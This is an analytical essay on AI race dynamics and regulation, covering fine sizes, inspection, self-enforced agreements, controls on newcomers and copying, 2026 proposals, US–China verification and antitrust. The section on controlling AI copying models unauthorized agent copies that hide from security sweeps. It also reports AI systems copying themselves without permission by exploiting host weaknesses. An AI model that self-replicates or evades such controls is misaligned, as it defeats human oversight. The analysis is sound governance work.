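Governments and developers will have to choose rules long before anyone has enough data to tell which explanation is right. A rule that solves the coordination problem in a stag hunt can be useless in a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that restrains today's leading developers may not affect a company nobody has heard of yet.

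### How large a fine would have to be

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a developer with a careful rival gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. To remove this gain of 2, a regulator needs an expected penalty above 2. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of catching the developer, so the fine must exceed 5 if inspectors catch 40% of fast developers and 20 if they catch 10%.

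A penalty that is too small can leave one developer racing alone. If the expected penalty is 1.5, a developer with a fast rival does better by being careful (0 against −0.5), but one with a careful rival still does better by going fast (3.5 against 3). In the stable outcome, one developer goes fast and accepts the fines while the other is careful.

The fine also has to grow in proportion to the payoffs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as Business Standard notes, but the fine for violating SB 53 is at most $1 million. OpenAI takes in that much in about eight minutes, based on the annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion that Axios reported. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. A developer might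 willingly pay either fine if it expected the violation to give it a lead of several months.

A power to block releases works differently, because a blocked developer never collects its winnings. If a blocked developer gets 0 and the regulator stops fast developers slightly more than 40% of the time, a developer with a careful rival does better by being careful too, even without a fine. Whether it also does better by being careful against a fast rival depends on how much a careful developer gains when the regulator stops that rival.

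Developers could also agree to share the winner's profits. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal to spread extraordinary AI profits more widely, and ask when such schemes reduce competitive pressure. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a developer that goes fast alone would have to give the careful one more than 2 of its 5 to make being careful the best choice whatever the rival did. Profits are easier to see than precautions, so no inspector would have to judge how careful anyone was, but a court would have to be able to make the winner pay.

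### What verification can do without a fine

In the first section's stag hunt, a developer only had to be two-thirds sure of its rival. Suppose A is 60% sure that B is careful, and an inspector visits B who would catch a fast developer 40% of the time and never accuses a careful one. If the inspector finds nothing, A's confidence rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 71%

and A should be careful. An inspector this unreliable needed a fine of more than 5 to keep order in the prisoner's dilemma. If A starts at 50%, one clean inspection raises its confidence to 63%, which is not enough, and a second independent one raises it to 74%.

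False alarms can undo this. Suppose the inspector also accuses 20% of careful developers. If A was 75% sure that B was careful and the inspector accuses B, A's confidence falls to 60%. A then goes fast, even though B is still more likely to be careful than not. An agreement of this kind therefore needs a way to check accusations before anyone acts on them.

What the inspector tells A also matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaders who knew a rival was close behind cut their own precautions. An inspector who reports only whether B has kept the rules gives A the assurance it needs without revealing how close the race is.

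### Agreements that people enforce themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had kept agreements for generations without a government to enforce them. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Neighbors can check compliance by counting cows, and the local official who fines an offender keeps half the fine.

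In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and if a fisher took one out of turn, the fisher whose turn it was would soon find him there.

Ostrom found that the first fine was often small and rose only for repeat offenders. In a prisoner's dilemma, fines that small should deter nobody. She argues that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe that others do. A small fine reminds the offender that people are watching and shows everyone else that rule-breakers get caught. If she is right, these villagers were in something closer to a stag hunt, and the monitoring mattered more to them than the size of the fine.

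Leading AI developers resemble Ostrom's villagers in some ways. They are few, they deal with each other for years, and their employees move between companies and talk. But a fisher who loses a good day's fishing to a cheat can retaliate the next week, while a developer that loses a race to superintelligence may never get the chance. It is also harder to measure how careful a developer is than to count a villager's cows, although it may be possible to count chips.

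The successful groups could also say who belonged and keep others out. At Bodrum, further along the same coast, larger boats entered the fishery in the 1970s, and the fishers never managed to agree on limits. Even AI developers that kept every promise to each other would face the same problem if anyone could start a rival.

### When regulation does harm

The race model of a hundred developers had a low-risk zone in which everyone was better off going fast. Han, Pereira and colleagues added sanctions and rewards to that model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021). Sanctions against fast developers can make the race safer in the dilemma zone, but in the low-risk zone they hold back innovation that would have benefited all the developers. Rewards for careful developers avoid this problem in several of the cases studied, because they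 can speed up careful work without slowing fast work.

In the earlier payoff table for that model, at a 20% risk of a setback, two fast developers get 0.60 each and two careful ones get 0.50 each. A fine of more than 0.70 that was certain to be imposed for going fast would make both developers careful and leave each 17% worse off.

In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han and his coauthors propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding pledge, and sanctioning only those that make it and break it. At a 20% risk, two developers would rather not sign, and they face no sanction for declining. At 60%, each gets a payoff of 0.50 if both sign and keep the pledge, compared with 0.30 if both go fast. A developer that breaks the pledge gains 0.10, so a small sanction is enough to deter it. They find that such pledges do well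 in every kind of short race they consider.

A developer has reason to sign, though, only if the pledge stops binding it when its rival refuses, because a developer that is careful alone gets a payoff of 0. The model also leaves out the public. Two developers that decline to sign at a 20% risk may benefit at other people's expense, and a voluntary pledge gives those people no way to object.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that most models of this kind have a single winner who takes everything and leave out users, whose trust or distrust can reward or punish a developer. They also warn against borrowing solutions from climate change, where everyone shares the risk. In AI, they argue, the winner gains a large advantage and bears more of the risk itself. It is plausible that the winner bears more of the risk when a product harms its maker's customers, but not when a superintelligence escapes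 control.

### Rules for developers that never signed

In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has to pay an effective fine, because every developer foresees it and is careful. Under selection, developers keep their habits regardless of the law, so a fine works only by shrinking those that pay it. In the earlier market example, fast developers grow 1.5-fold a year and careful ones 1.2-fold. If inspectors catch 40% of the fast developers each year, the fine must take away more than half the business of each one caught for the fast group to lose ground.

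If all of today's leaders signed an agreement to be careful and kept it perfectly, a newcomer outside the agreement that started with 1% of the market and grew 2.4-fold a year would match all of them combined in about seven years. The leaders could not speed up in response because the agreement would forbid it.

A rule against selection therefore has to cover entry, copying and deployment. The entry rule should apply to any developer whose models reach a set level of capability, instead of naming companies. The copying rule should cover published weights, stolen weights and distillation, all of which can give a careless developer abilities that a careful one spent years building. Deployment may offer the most control. If countries with 80% of the world's spending on AI admitted only tested models, an untested developer could win at most 20% of that spending, however fast it grew.

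Governments have done something like this before. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from trading in those chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. But a ban on sales would not stop a developer that needs no customers, such as an army or a company that uses its models mainly to build better ones.

The incentive explanation can also justify rules for outsiders, since an outsider is another rival that may move fast. But it gives the leaders little reason to worry about a company with 1% of the market until that company could plausibly win. The selection explanation gives them a reason to act while the company is still small.

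### Control over the copying of AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply the same thinking to AI systems themselves. They propose restricting AI replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages.

They want central human control over replication to be complete because they expect partial control to be self-defeating. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they compare attempts to control evolving AI to antibiotics, whose wide use promotes resistance. They say such attempts will likewise select for the ability to evade control "unless 100% efficient".

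Suppose 1,000 unauthorized copies of AI agents are running on other people's computers, and 10 of them happen to be good at hiding. Each sweep by security teams removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of those good at hiding. Between sweeps, the survivors triple.

| Sweeps | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 89 | 23 | 112 |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | 59 |
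| 8 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,297 | 1,297 |

The security teams would think they had nearly won after four sweeps, but after twelve they would face more copies than at the start, all of them good at hiding.

By the same arithmetic, control does not need to be perfect. If each sweep removed more than two-thirds of the hidden copies, they would die out too, because tripling would not make up for the losses. People eradicated smallpox without stopping every infection. But the teams would have to stay above that rate for every variant, including any that appear later.

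In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They grant that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They add that judging systems by their behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

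A regulator would still have to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems, debated earlier, is hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing whether the whole system of agents around a model can evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is.

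Someone who thought only about incentives could have proposed controls on copying. A developer that publishes its weights gains users and goodwill, while other people suffer most of the harm if someone misuses the model. Economists routinely recommend rules for such cases, and they also know that companies look for ways around rules. Zvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy, and he doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game.

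Someone relying on the incentive explanation would probably have missed evasion that nobody intends. The hidden copies in the example do not choose to hide in response to the sweeps, and if they have no owner, there is nobody to fine. Prevention before release is therefore much more useful against this danger than a penalty afterwards. But central control of copying would need the consent of every state with enough computing power to ignore it, and getting rivals to consent is a coordination problem.

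### The proposals of autumn 2026

The main American proposals and the talks with China differ in how much they would ask of anyone.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What someone would check | Violators | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Each company's own controls | No penalty | No provision |
| Amodei's principles for a federal law | Frontier developers | Risks, safeguards and pace of self-improvement | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | Export controls on chips |
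| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers that agree to them | Safeguards at each capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | None | None |

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and is only "morally binding", in Trump's words. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

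The Accord would do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that broke it would lose only some reputation. It could help in a stag hunt by assuring each company that its rivals were complying, but the auditors report to each company's own board. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes no promise to show the results to rivals or the public. OpenAI's auditor could be satisfied without making Google any more confident that OpenAI was complying. The signatories did say it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

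Amodei's principles come closest to what a prisoner's dilemma requires. As described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors do inside banks. Regulators could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that obeyed the law could still be sued.

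The same evaluators could reassure rivals in a stag hunt if the rivals learned what the evaluators found. Zvi agrees with most of the principles but asks who would audit the risk reports and what would happen after a bad one. Amodei also gives no figures for the capability thresholds at which a regulator should step in, and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

Under the selection account, the exemption for smaller companies would be a sensible way to save enforcement effort if the law applied to any company that reached the frontier. A careless newcomer would then have to change its ways just as it became dangerous. If the law applied only to companies above a certain size, the exemption would leave a gap, because a small company that copied a leading model could escape the law. Chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centers would slow foreign outsiders, but they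 may also make China less willing to believe that a joint slowdown is about safety.

One of Amodei's principles amounts to a limit on AI reproduction. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. In the earlier calculation, fast AI models caught up with careful ones in ten generations of three months each. If the wait added 60 to 90 days to every generation, ten generations would take four to five years instead of two and a half. The real delay would probably be much shorter, since Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a total delay of only 126 days.

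Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the Democrats' takeover of both houses in January 2027 to make one more likely, though the White House may resist.

### Measuring how capable a model is

Altman and Brockman published their own plan a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they argue that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind.

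This might be enough in a stag hunt, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan sets no first limit, names nobody to verify it, specifies no consequence for a developer that ignores it, and gives governments no specific role.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next pieces of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

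Perplexity scores are hard to compare because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model splits a page into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 4. If another splits it into 125 pieces and gives the whole page the same probability, its perplexity is about 3.0, which looks better even though it predicts the page equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per letter, but they would also have to use the same texts and make sure that no model had been trained on them. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

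Publishing perplexity scores could do harm, as in the Armstrong model, because they show how capable a developer's models are but not how careful the developer has been. The scores would be more useful if published with a report on safeguards by someone outside the company.

### What the United States and China could verify

On 25 September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither country has to limit anything. Such a channel can still help two states that are already careful, because one can explain that an escaped system was an accident before the other treats it as an attack or an excuse to speed up.

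ABC News reports that Amodei considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible of several further steps. He thinks agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties relied on satellites to count missile silos, but satellites cannot show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

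In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to detect secret training runs. AI chips would occasionally store a record of the model they are training, developers would log each large training run, and inspectors would check the records on a sample of chips against the logs. If 1% of a country's chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so they would also have to trace chips from the factory.

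*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor them, and programs for whistleblowers. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88%. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would lower the necessary fine from about 6.7 to 2.3. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

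The most detailed draft treaty comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Their *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. They would track AI chips, verify how owners use them, and keep them from countries that refused to join.

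This draft covers more of what the selection account requires than any of the autumn proposals, because it applies to newcomers and to research as well as to today's leaders. But it relies on tracking chips. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, more of the danger will come from untracked computers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could make the treaty less effective. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

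### May competitors agree to slow down?

If developers agreed to slow down together without a law requiring it, their agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise among rivals to release nothing new for six months closely resembles one.

Concern for safety may not excuse an agreement to slow AI development under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, which is close to the argument for an AI slowdown. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Regulators also have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the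 big American carmakers, claiming they had used an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled.

A developer can slow down, let evaluators in and publish its test results without any agreement. This may be what Altman meant when he said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. It is legally riskier for developers to exchange release plans and promise to wait for each other, but in a stag hunt they may need to do so. Congress could grant them an exemption. They could also ask for a law that slows them all, since American courts generally let competitors lobby together.

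Economists also have reason to doubt that a private slowdown would last, because a cartel that holds back its products leaves customers for outsiders to win. The selection explanation predicts the same for careful developers, so an antitrust exemption that let the leading developers agree to slow down but did nothing about outsiders could help the outsiders.

### Sacks's charge and the newcomer

David Sacks went further and accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, using fear to get rules that suit it. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, which was awkward for Sacks's critics. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei supports letting states set stricter rules.

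The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture happens over years and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. This is a fair point about how the rules begin, but it is less reassuring about how an agency will behave ten years later. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies also counts against the charge of capture, as does his waiting period, which would burden whichever company had the best model most. But his chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

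If the AI race is a coordination failure among the leading developers, their motives for supporting regulation matter little. A law that Anthropic wanted for selfish reasons could still make every developer careful. If the race is a process of natural selection, the charge that leading developers support regulation out of self-interest is harder to answer, because the remedy is to stop careless newcomers from growing, and a rule that does this also protects established companies.

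The remedy avoids regulatory capture only if careful newcomers can still enter the market. Tests that cost every developer $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of OpenAI's annualized revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. The start-up would have a better chance if developers had to pay for tests only once their models reached a dangerous level of capability, or if the government paid.

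It also matters who writes the tests. In 1980 steel companies packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 recruits to vote down a safety standard that would have approved plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A maker of plastic pipes sued and eventually won in the Supreme Court. Under the White House Accord, the signatory companies themselves meet to set safety standards for AI.
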